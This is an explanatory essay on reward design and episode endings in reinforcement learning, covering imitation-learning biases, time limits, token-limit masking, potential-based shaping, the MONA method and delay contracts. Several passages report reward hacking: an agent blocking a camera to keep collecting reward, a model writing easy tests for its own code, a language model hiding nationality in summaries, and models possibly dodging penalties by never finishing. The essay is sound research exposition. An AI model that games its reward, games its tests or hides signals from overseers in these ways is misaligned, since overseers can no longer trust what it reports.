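*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two tiny environments that differ only in whether each move earns or loses 1 point. Both have three states. From the first state, the agent always moves to the second, and from there it can go back to the first or on to a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten moves.

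Ending the episode takes at least two moves. In the first version, ending it in two moves gives a return of 2, while going back and forth until the limit gives 10, so the best policy is never to end the episode. In the second version, the returns are −2 and −10, so the best policy is to end it as soon as possible. Adding 2 to every reward in the second version would turn it into the first and reverse the best policy.

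### Rewards learned from an expert

Freire and colleagues designed these environments to test programs that learn from people. Some of these programs imitate an expert without access to the true rewards. One family of methods, *adversarial imitation learning*, trains the agent together with a second model, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward when D is higher, so it learns to act like the expert.

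Programs turn D into a reward in different ways. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D, never positive | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank steps in the same order, but they differ in whether they encourage the agent to end an episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the effect of the positive formula *survival bias*, because it rewards the agent for staying in the episode whatever it does. The negative formula causes *termination bias*, which makes the agent try to end the episode as soon as it can, in any way it can. The paper calls the third formula neutral.

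Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert when every move earned a point, but did worse than random when every move lost one. The third did the opposite. A researcher who tried only one environment could easily have mistaken an implementation's bias for skill.

A different method, which learned its reward from comparisons between stretches of behavior, sometimes matched the expert and sometimes did no better than chance. It compared stretches of equal length and ignored whether a stretch ended the episode, so every stretch earned the same reward. The agent therefore kept its initial random reward function, and whether it ended the episode depended on chance.

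### Why the imitator circles

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) also uses a three-state example to show how survival bias arises. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent goes from the first state to the second and back before taking the same path to the goal.

With the positive formula, the agent's steps earn the following rewards:

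- **Stepping back** earns 0, because the expert never does it.
- **Going from the first state to the second** makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69.
- **Going to the goal** makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.

At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The agent's detour is worth about 2.44, because it collects the 0.69 twice. The detour would be worse than the expert's route only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2 percent of the reward for the last one.

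Jena and colleagues consider an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert one, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). This return is greater than R when γ is above about 0.618, and about 50 times R when γ = 0.99. The agent is like the worker with a wage, except that it receives a reward only every second step. Its loop is also a positive circuit, like those that human trainers created with too much praise.

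A real discriminator keeps learning, which should make circling less attractive. If the agent never finishes, only the expert reaches the final step, so the reward for that step rises. But programs usually cap the reward to keep training stable, and the bias persisted in experiments. Jena and colleagues tested the positive formula in five small mazes. The agents completed the task in 3 percent of runs in an empty room and never in the other four mazes. Their episodes always ended up running to the time limit.

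Survival bias can also make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Their discriminator had learned nothing and gave D = 0.5 for every step. The agent had seen no demonstrations, but the resulting constant reward was enough to teach it to stay upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a program that directly copied the expert's actions.

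### A reward for having finished

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by letting the discriminator decide what the end of an episode is worth. Their method works as follows:

1. When a run reaches a terminal state, the program adds an *absorbing state*, which leads only back to itself. It does this for both the expert's demonstrations and the agent's own runs.
2. An extra input tells the discriminator whether a state is absorbing. In the absorbing state, this input is 1 and all the others are 0.
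3. The discriminator judges the absorbing state like any other, so the agent receives a learned reward rₐ there instead of an automatic zero.
4. The agent counts this reward for all later steps, which adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the reward for its last action.

The program could calculate the value directly with the formula from the fourth step, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the learning algorithm estimated it instead.

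The untrained discriminator shows why this works. With the positive formula, an agent earns 0.69 per step forever whether it stays in the task or finishes now. Both choices are worth about 69 points at γ = 0.99, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With the negative formula, both are worth about −69.

As the discriminator learns, its rewards start to favor whatever the expert did. The absorbing state's reward rises if the expert finishes while the agent dawdles, because that state is then more typical of the expert. It drops if the agent falls over while the expert keeps walking. Knox and Stone had a similar aim when they sent their agent back to the start and kept counting its rewards. In both methods, finishing no longer automatically cuts off reward.

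Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With a learned reward for that state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

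### When there are several ways to end

The method has a weakness when an episode can end in failure as well as success, because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues used a maze with four doors of different colors. Opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. They compared four kinds of reward over 60 runs each, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task.

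| Task | Positive | Negative | Learned absorbing reward | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Open the red door out of four | 0 | 93 | 26 | 97 |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0 | 83 | 70 | 91 |
| Reach the goal and avoid lava | 0 | 85 | 76 | 97 |

With the learned absorbing reward, agents chose the red door about as often as they would by chance. At γ = 0.99, the absorbing state counts as much as 99 ordinary steps, so the reward for opening the right door may have been too small to matter. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original method might have done better.

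The neutral formula did best in these mazes because the penalty for a wrong action equals the reward for a right one, so an agent gains nothing by looping. It isn't a general solution, though. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested it on six simulated control tasks. It failed almost completely on three walking robots, including Hopper, while the positive formula worked on all six tasks.

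Survival bias can explain this result, which Wang presents as a conflict with the results of Kostrikov and colleagues. Episodes for the three walking robots end when the robot falls over, so a bias towards staying in the episode helps them. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the clumsy agent from the expert, which makes the neutral reward negative. As Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out, the agent then learns to end the episode quickly instead of walking.

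### Falling over when the rewards continue

These imitation experiments date from 2018 to 2021. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, studied a related choice for agents with ordinary rewards. They trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. In one version, a fall ended the episode. In the other, a robot that fell lost 10 points and went back to the start, and its later rewards still counted.

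Robots in the second version usually fell more often and earned more per step. With one algorithm, a humanoid robot fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned 8.0 points per step, compared with about 1 fall and 6.2 points for a robot trained with falls ending the episode. The robot that fell less was protecting its source of reward, while the other could take risks because its rewards resumed after a fall.

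A larger penalty for falling made the robots fall less often without ending their reward. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100 per fall, the humanoid's falls dropped from about 215 to 2. It slowed down very little, since it still earned 7.6 points per step before fall penalties were subtracted.

Once a task has no ending, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, but it can still make that policy harder to learn. When Wan and colleagues added 100 points to every reward, nearly all of their agents did much worse, and some did worse than random. The large constant made it hard for the algorithms to learn the small differences between states. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward largely solved the problem.

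### Ending a task and cutting it off

An episode can also stop because something outside the task cuts it off, such as a limit of 1,000 steps. This is called a *truncation*. The task itself hasn't ended, so it isn't obvious that the agent's future is worth zero. An ending that belongs to the task, such as a robot's fall or the worker's "done" button, is called a *termination*.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the right treatment depends on why the limit is there.

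If the time limit is part of the task, the agent has to do as well as it can before time runs out. Reward after the limit is then zero, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. Otherwise, a state with one step remaining looks the same as a state with a hundred, although the best action may be different.

Designers often cut episodes short so that the agent can practise from many starting points. If the limit is only a training device, the task would have continued, so the learner should estimate what the agent would have earned after the cut. At ordinary steps, many algorithms already estimate the value of a state as the reward for the next step plus γ times the estimated value of the state that follows, which is called *bootstrapping*. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at a time limit too, and setting the future value to zero only when the task itself ends.

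### One last step, two answers

The two treatments can give opposite incentives to finish. Suppose the worker earns 1 coin for each step and 10 coins for pressing "done", with γ = 0.99, and the training program stops every episode after 100 steps. She reaches step 100 without pressing it.

If the limit is part of the job, one more step earns 1 coin and then nothing, so she should press the button. If the limit is only a training device, one more step earns 1 coin and leaves the job open, which is still worth 100 coins if she never finishes. Carrying on is then worth 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100 coins, so she should not press the button.

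The answers switch if the open job costs her 1 coin per step and finishing costs 5. With a real limit, she should let the job expire and lose only 1 coin, but with bootstrapping she should press now, because waiting one step and then pressing would cost 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95 coins, instead of 5.

| Job | Press on step 100 | Carry on, with nothing after the limit | Carry on, with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
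| Earns 1 per step, finishing earns 10 | 10 | **1** | **100** |
| Costs 1 per step, finishing costs 5 | −5 | **−1** | **−5.95** |

So neither treatment always encourages an agent to finish. In the job with a wage, bootstrapping makes the worker give up the completion reward, but in the costly job it stops her from waiting out the limit to avoid the work of finishing.

The worker also needs a clock if the time limit is real. Without one, the limit acts like a chance of about 1 percent at each step that the episode will end. Waiting is then better than pressing at any wage above about 0.2 coins, so the worker with a wage of 1 coin never presses and misses the 10 coins she would have collected with a clock.

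### What the robots did at the limit

Pardo and colleagues saw similar differences in trained agents. In a small grid, one goal was worth 50 points and another 20, each move subtracted 1 point, and an episode lasted three steps. An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed still. An agent that didn't know the remaining time, and treated the limit as an ending, headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time. When that agent used bootstrapping instead, it learned to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere in the grid.

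In the Hopper task, an agent that could observe the time hopped forward and then dived just before the time limit, because falling after the limit would not reduce its reward. This strategy works well for a 300-step episode but is a poor way to keep moving for longer. An agent trained with bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps then hopped for at least a million steps.

With no discounting and no clock, the standard agent sometimes learned to stay in place and collect a bonus for not falling. Pardo and colleagues also found that training was very unstable in this setting, so the agent may just have failed to learn to hop, although its behavior looks like a deliberate choice to collect a safe reward.

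### When a response runs out of tokens

If a language model reaches the token limit before it ends its response, the training program truncates the response, which usually means that it contains no final answer. The program can then treat it in one of three ways:

- **Count it as wrong.** The response gets the same reward as a wrong answer.
- **Mask it.** The model learns nothing from the response, good or bad.
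- **Charge for length.** The reward falls gradually as the response approaches the limit.

To save computing power, developers often train with a shorter limit than users will face, so the limit is partly a training convenience. Bootstrapping would then be the natural treatment, but it needs an estimate of an unfinished response's value, which training programs that only compare several attempts at the same problem don't produce. Masking avoids treating an unfinished response as a failure, but it doesn't supply that estimate.

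*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested masking and a length penalty on a 32-billion-parameter model. Correct answers scored 1 point and wrong ones scored -1. The length penalty started at 16,384 tokens and rose steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, therefore scored 0.5 if correct and -1.5 if wrong.

Without either change, the model solved 30 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Masking raised this to 36 percent. Another change raised it to 38 percent, and the length penalty then raised it to 41 percent. Each gain came on top of the earlier changes, so the scores don't show how much each change would have added on its own.

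### Does masking improve accuracy?

Other experiments suggest that masking helps most when the token limit is short. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model in four stages with increasing limits. In the first stage, the limit was about 8,000 tokens. About 30 percent of responses initially exceeded it, and masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared at 24,000.

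At 32,000 tokens, masking made the results worse. The model trained without it scored 71.4 percent on AIME 2024, and the model trained with it scored 70.2 percent. That difference is small, since such a score typically varies by about 0.7 points between repeated tests. The gap was larger on a recent set of programming problems, at 48.0 percent without masking and 45.1 percent with it.

The masked model may have lost some points because it ran out of tokens before finishing some responses. When the researchers allowed both models 64,000 tokens in testing, the gap between them on AIME 2024 shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. But the gap in programming stayed at about 3 points, so unfinished responses can't be the whole explanation.

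In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared common training techniques on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They found that masking improved accuracy on problems that need short or medium-length reasoning but helped little on those that need very long reasoning.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree about the short limit in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, with and without masking, then tested it with a limit of 32,000. All versions were equally accurate. The two teams started from different models, which may explain the disagreement.

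Counting truncated responses as wrong also did no lasting harm in He and colleagues' experiments. A similar model trained this way learned to write about 5,400 tokens per response instead of 12,500, with comparable accuracy. When they later raised the length limit, its responses grew longer again and its accuracy improved.

### Can a failing model escape by never finishing?

Masking creates a possible loophole. If a wrong answer brings a penalty and a truncated response brings none, a model heading for a wrong answer can avoid the penalty by writing until the program cuts it off.

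He and colleagues tested two kinds of masking, which differ in how the program calculates the average that it compares each response with. In the first, it leaves truncated responses out of the average. In the second, it includes them as failures but still doesn't penalise them. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 5 are right, 5 are wrong and 6 run out of tokens. After the usual rescaling, the attempts have these advantages:

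| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Masked but included in the average | +1.48 | −0.67 | 0 |

Without masking, the model loses nothing by giving an answer it is unsure of, because running out of tokens is just as bad as being wrong. Both kinds of masking make running out of tokens better than being wrong. When the average includes truncated responses, finished responses have an average advantage of about +0.4, so training still encourages the model to finish. When the average excludes truncated responses, finished responses have an average advantage of zero, so training no longer does.

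The results followed the same order. At the start, the program truncated about 40 percent of responses, and without masking this share fell sharply. When the program masked truncated responses and left them out of the average, the share rose steadily. The model became more accurate on the responses it finished, but its overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". The second kind of masking gave results in between.

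Overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. If 60 percent finish and half of them are right, the model solves 30 percent of the problems. If it learned to abandon its worst attempts, it might finish only 40 percent and get 70 percent of those right. Its accuracy on finished responses would rise, but it would solve only 28 percent of the problems. A researcher who reported only the accuracy of finished responses would miss this drop.

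The data are consistent with the model using the loophole, but they don't prove that it ran over the limit to avoid being wrong. Without a penalty for length, it might have learned to reason for longer, and some responses that would have been right no longer fitted within the limit. The test with 32,000 tokens counts somewhat against the idea that the longer reasoning was better, because the masked model had room to finish and was no more accurate than the others. He and colleagues suggest that the masked model may have improved less because masking left it with fewer responses to learn from.

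A researcher could separate these explanations by letting the model finish its truncated responses. If it was avoiding a penalty, most of the completed answers should be wrong, and at a higher rate than for a model trained without masking on the same problems. If it was only reasoning for longer, many should be right.

Even if the loophole explains the result, the model was avoiding a loss rather than keeping a source of reward alive, because the extra tokens earned it no reward. A length penalty, without masking, would close the loophole. Under the penalty in *DAPO*, a short wrong answer loses 1 point, while a response that reaches the length limit loses 2, one for having no answer and one for its length.

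A model can also weaken a penalty without reaching the limit. Some training programs average the penalty for a response over its tokens, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. According to *DAPO*, this failed to discourage the repetition and gibberish that often fill very long responses, and led to unhealthy growth in length. Giving every token in the batch equal weight made the growth healthier, though it raised accuracy by only 1 point.

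## Rewards, horizons and deadlines that make finishing pay

A designer who can't change how an episode ends can still change the rewards the agent receives before it ends. The most direct methods change the worker's inequality by raising the completion reward, or penalizing every step, until the agent no longer gains by waiting one more step.

### A bigger prize or a charge for waiting

At γ = 0.99, the worker finishes only if the completion reward exceeds 100 times her wage per step. If she finds a way to earn 3 coins per step instead of 1, the threshold rises from 100 coins to 300. The designer therefore has to know about the richest source of reward in the task, and the team that trained the CoastRunners boat evidently didn't know about the lagoon. A large completion reward also increases the incentive to fool whatever checks that the job is done.

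A charge can be much smaller. If the completion reward is 10 coins and the wage is 1 coin per step, a charge of just over 0.9 coins per step is enough, because it cuts her net wage below the 0.1 coins she loses by delaying the reward one step. Without discounting, she loses nothing by delaying, so the charge has to exceed the whole wage.

Honest work then loses money too. Suppose there is no discounting, part of the repair is still unfinished, and the worker can press a second button to give up the job for no pay. With a charge of 1.5 coins, each step of work costs her a net 0.5 coins. She completes a 15-step repair, which leaves her with 2.5 of her 10 coins, but gives up a 30-step repair immediately.

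A charge only slightly above the wage would avoid this, but the designer may not know the wage that precisely. If the wage could be anywhere between 1 and 1.2 coins, the charge has to exceed 1.2. A worker who earns only 1 coin then gives up any repair longer than 50 steps. With a 20 percent chance of success, she gives up any repair longer than 10 steps.

The designer could also fine her for giving up, but this can bring the delay back. Suppose the repair turns out to be impossible, the fine is 20 coins, each step costs a net 0.1 coins and γ is 0.99. Staying forever costs the equivalent of 10 coins today, which is less than the fine, so she does best to keep putting off giving up, as the debtor puts off his loss.

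### Paying once

If the designer rewards each event only the first time it happens, an agent earns nothing by repeating a cycle. Under this rule, Metoyer's agents with the uncapped bonus would have earned only about a quarter of a point from their first pick-up, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal.

The agent may still make detours to collect every one-off reward before it finishes the task. But the number of these rewards is limited, so they don't give it a reason to keep going indefinitely.

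Rewarding each event only once works well only if the agent can track which rewards it has already collected. Otherwise, picking up a key sometimes earns a reward and sometimes earns nothing, and the agent can't predict which. An agent may also have good reason to repeat an event. If it drops the key by accident, for example, it gets no reward for picking it up again.

The designer must also decide what counts as the same event. This is easy for a key but hard for a written solution, where a language model can split one calculation into several steps, each of them new. Rewarding each event only once doesn't stop the model from inflating the number of steps unless the scorer detects that the extra steps add nothing.

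A one-off bonus also doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. The agent can pick up the key, collect the bonus, then throw the key away without losing the bonus. The designer can fix this by subtracting reward when the agent loses progress, as well as adding reward when it makes progress.

### Charging for steps backwards

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The program learned to ride in a loop, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell explained such failures and worked out which extra rewards are safe to add to any task.

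Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The potential can be any measure of progress, such as closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. Without discounting, this is just the rise in potential. An agent that moves from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3 earns 1 point, and loses it again if it moves back. Around a loop through states a, b and c, the payments are

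(Φ(b) − Φ(a)) + (Φ(c) − Φ(b)) + (Φ(a) − Φ(c)) = 0.

In a loop of any length, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so circling earns no extra reward.

With discounting, the factor γ in the formula also keeps the agent from profiting by looping, though less obviously. At γ = 0.9, moving from potential 2 to potential 3 earns 0.9 × 3 − 2, or 0.7 points. Moving back loses 1.2 points, which count as 1.08 because they come a step later, so the loop loses 0.38 points overall.

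This loss doesn't bias the agent against loops, because the loop also postpones all later shaping payments. To see this, add up the payments over an endless future that starts in state s₀:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first cancels, which leaves −Φ(s₀). From a state with potential 2, the total is always −2. An agent that first makes the two-step loop loses 0.38 points, then gets the same −2 discounted to −1.62 because it comes two steps later, so its total is still −2.

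The shaping rewards therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. They can still help the agent, because it gets feedback on its progress at each step instead of only at the end. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward for moving between states preserves the best policy in every environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know more about the task to be sure.

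This guarantee applies to bad incentives as well as good ones. If circling was the best policy for the score in CoastRunners, it would have remained the best however much potential-based shaping the designers added for progress round the course. To change the best policy, they would have had to change the reward for the targets.

The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which an agent may not learn. Metoyer's reward for relieving needs was close to potential-based shaping, because the rewards cancelled out over an episode. Most agents in the first maze still exploited it repeatedly when their needs grew fastest.

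### Settling up at the end

An episode that ends after T steps stops the cancellation early. The shaping payments then add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s_T is the terminal state. The first term depends on how and when the episode ended, so it can change the best policy. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes it.

Suppose a repair has nine easy stages that each cost half a coin of effort, and a tenth that the worker can't complete. There is no discounting, and she can give up at any time. Without shaping, she should give up at once. If her potential rises by 1 with each stage and she keeps it when she gives up, she should complete the nine stages, collect 9 coins for 4.5 coins of effort and then give up. If giving up has a potential of zero, she has to pay back the 9 coins when she does so, and she gains nothing by starting.

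A worker who completes the repair also pays back her progress payments at the end. Those payments were only there to guide her, and she keeps her full completion reward.

Getting the end wrong can also create prolongation. Take an open job that always has a potential of −100, with γ = 0.99. Each step that leaves it open then earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or 1 coin. This is exactly the worker's wage. If the closed job has a potential of zero, closing it earns 0 + 100, or 100 coins. She gets the same value from the wage and the closing payment together whenever she closes the job:

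| When she closes the job | Wages, discounted | Closing payment, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After 10 steps | 9.6 | 90.4 | 100 |
| After 100 steps | 63.4 | 36.6 | 100 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If a designer adds 1 coin to every step but forgets the closing payment, the agent has a reason never to finish. With the closing payment, any further reward for a good repair makes the agent finish at once. The designer has to make the closing payment for every kind of ending, including giving up, or it will also affect which ending the agent prefers.

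If a time limit really ends the task, the state reached at the limit should have zero potential. If the limit only cuts the episode short and the program estimates the value of carrying on, that state should keep its ordinary potential.

### Counting only the weakest step

Language models that write long solutions need a different remedy, because it is hard to assign a potential to a half-finished argument. Scoring a solution by its weakest step removes the gain from adding steps and doesn't require a measure of progress. If the lowest of ten step scores is 0.4, an eleventh step can lower the minimum but can't raise it.

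Cheng and colleagues took this rule from a common way of using process reward models after training, in which a program generates many solutions to a problem and picks the one whose weakest step scores highest. In training, the rule gives each step up to the weakest one the weakest step's score as its return, and gives later steps nothing. In the example where the model earned more by stopping after its thinking, this rule discouraged every step, and the first wrong step most of all.

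Their program approximates the minimum by giving each step a weight that falls as its score rises. The weight is proportional to e^(−score/τ), and the program multiplies each score by its weight before adding them up. A setting called the temperature, τ, determines how closely the result follows the minimum. Suppose one step scores 0 and all the others score 1:

| Good steps added to the bad one | Total at τ = 0.1 | Total at τ = 1 |
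|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.97 |

Cheng and colleagues trained with a temperature of 0.1, at which padding a flawed solution with good steps adds almost no reward. At a temperature of 1, a model could use such padding to offset its mistake.

The rule can also encourage a model to stop too early. An extra step can never raise the score, so a model that earns only process rewards gains nothing by continuing after a good opening. This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues eventually got replies such as "Thank you". In their main run without rewards for right answers, the problem appeared at training step 270, when the process reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same problem in every experiment without those rewards.

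The best remedy tested was to add rewards for right answers on some of the problems. The rule for combining step scores stopped the model from padding, and the added rewards gave it an incentive to reach a right answer. With answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems, training remained stable and the average result on the five benchmarks rose to 53.3 percent, compared with 49.3 percent with process rewards alone and 48.3 percent with rewards for right answers alone. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, but the two smaller comparisons on other models also favored the mixture.

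### A camera and two boxes

A designer can make the agent consider less of the future instead of changing the rewards. A lower discount factor does this gradually, but it can also leave an agent unable to find its way to the goal, as happened with Knox and Stone's agents.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to shorten the horizon without losing all foresight. One of its tests, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees it go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step.

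The agent can collect a second point by first using a box to block the camera's view. The episode then continues after a box goes in, so the agent can push in the other one too. Without discounting, this is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

Camera Dropbox comes closer to prolongation than most experiments, because completing the task should end the agent's chance to earn more reward, and the agent acts to prevent this. It also involves tampering, since the agent interferes with the camera used to determine when the episode is over. However, the reward runs out after two boxes. Farquhar and colleagues included a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage quick completion, but it was too small to outweigh the reward for the second box.

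Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval limits an agent's *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which it adds up its rewards. An agent with a horizon of one step considers only the reward for its next action. Such an agent would otherwise have no reason to start pushing a box towards a distant hole, so it also receives an *approval* reward, based on an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens afterwards.

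With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Blocking it brings no reward for several steps and the overseer doesn't approve of it, so it's only worthwhile for an agent that looks far enough ahead to count the reward from the second box.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons sometimes failed at the task. A longer horizon helped because the agents could rely more on the actual reward. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to exploit the camera. However, a designer who doesn't know about the exploit would have trouble finding that range.

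These agents had unusually good guidance, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, with each state scored by how well that policy would do from there. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated the agents' policies with a method that works out the best action for each horizon, so the main result doesn't depend on what a learning algorithm happened to find. The result is good evidence that a short horizon removes the incentive to block the camera, but much weaker evidence about whether a person could supply equally good approval in a complicated task.

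Potential-based shaping with the same numbers would not have stopped the exploit. The shaping rewards cancel over a whole episode, so two boxes still earn more reward than one. A short-sighted agent acts on each reward without considering the later ones that would cancel it, so the approval can change which plan it prefers.

### A gain within one step

A short horizon doesn't help if the agent can gain from a single step of delay. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve this kind of problem, and the worker's job is an example of it.

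Suppose she has finished the repair and can collect 10 coins by pressing the button, with a wage of 1 coin per step and γ = 0.99. An overseer who expects her to press it on the next step values an open job at 9.9 coins. Waiting is worth 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 coins, so she waits even with a horizon of one step. The comparison is the same at the next step, so she keeps waiting and the overseer's expectation is wrong every time.

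Without any approval, a horizon of one step makes her press, since she compares 10 coins with 1. But with a horizon of two steps, she plans to collect one more wage and then the completion reward, and she never carries out the second part. To make her finish, the overseer has to value waiting at less than 9 coins, which requires noticing that the repair is done.

### What the overseer can't see coming

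Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models on two-step tasks. One was the test-writing task that Fu described, in which an agent wrote easy tests for its own program. A model trained in the ordinary way earned a high reward but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with a one-step horizon earned less measured reward but did better on those tests. Every episode had exactly two steps, so the model could not prolong it.

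In the other task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not when trained with a one-step horizon.

The hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model complete the decision from each summary and rewarded summaries that led to right answers, so the model learned to influence the copy. An overseer who wants the protection of a short horizon therefore has to judge an action by whether it seems sensible, rather than simply reward whatever worked.

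This limits how good the agent can become. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts at first took for a mistake, and an overseer wouldn't have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary ones. In 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the day, because they thought monitoring would be enough for those. They intended it for much more capable agents whose plans people can no longer check.

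### When only the worker knows she has finished

Most of these remedies assume that the designer can tell when the task is done. A customer who pays a repairer by the hour often can't, and a deadline only partly helps, because a worker who knows when the deadline falls and can finish in one step will wait until the last step before it. Economists have studied what a sponsor should do when the worker knows more than the sponsor about the work's progress.

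*Strategic Delay in R&D Projects* (Schulte and Verbeck, 2021) considers a research project with two periods. The researcher can hide a result but can't fake one. If he succeeds in the first period and hides the result, he can do nothing in the second and then collect the reward for a late success.

To prevent this, the reward for an early success has to be at least as large as the discounted reward for a late one. Suppose the sponsor needs to offer $50,000 for a late success to make a second attempt worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, she then has to offer at least $45,000 for an early one. If she badly wants an early result, she would offer that much anyway, so the researcher's secret costs her nothing.

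If she mainly wants a result eventually, whether early or late, the two rewards conflict, because she can't encourage a second attempt without also making it attractive to hide the first success. The best contract then changes how hard the researcher works in both periods and makes an early success more likely than she would ideally choose. If this distortion hurts her too much, she does better to start the project in the second period, when he has no time left to hide anything. The researcher never actually hides a result under either plan, but his opportunity to do so still harms her by distorting his effort or delaying the start.

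### A reward that shrinks towards the deadline

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs money for as long as it runs. The researcher can spend the money on the work or divert it for his own benefit. If he keeps working, he will eventually succeed, but the timing is random.

For a project that needs one breakthrough, the best contract sets a deadline T and pays

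φ(1/λ + T − t)

for a success at time t. Here φ is what the researcher can gain per week by diverting the money, and λ is the rate at which work produces a breakthrough. The first part, φ/λ, makes working as attractive as diverting at that moment. The second part, φ(T − t), repays him for what he could have diverted between finishing and the deadline.

Suppose a breakthrough takes ten weeks of work on average, so λ is 0.1 per week, and the researcher can gain $1,000 a week by diverting money. The project costs $2,000 a week and a success is worth $100,000. The best deadline is then 20.8 weeks. The reward starts at about $30,800 and falls by $1,000 a week to $10,000. If the researcher concealed a finished project for a week, he would gain $1,000 in diverted money but lose $1,000 of his reward.

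The second part of the reward replaces the income that the researcher loses by finishing, as the closing payment of 100 coins does when the wage is endless. A deadline makes that income finite, and less of it remains as the deadline approaches, so the sponsor can pay a smaller reward. Unlike a weekly charge, a shrinking reward gives the researcher no reason to quit to avoid losses, because finishing before the deadline always pays something.

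The drawback is that, with these numbers, the sponsor cancels the 12.5 percent of projects still unfinished at the deadline, even though the researcher has worked throughout and all of them would eventually have succeeded. If he could gain $2,000 a week by diverting money, the best deadline would be 13.9 weeks and she would cancel 25 percent. If he couldn't gain anything by diverting it, she would set no deadline.

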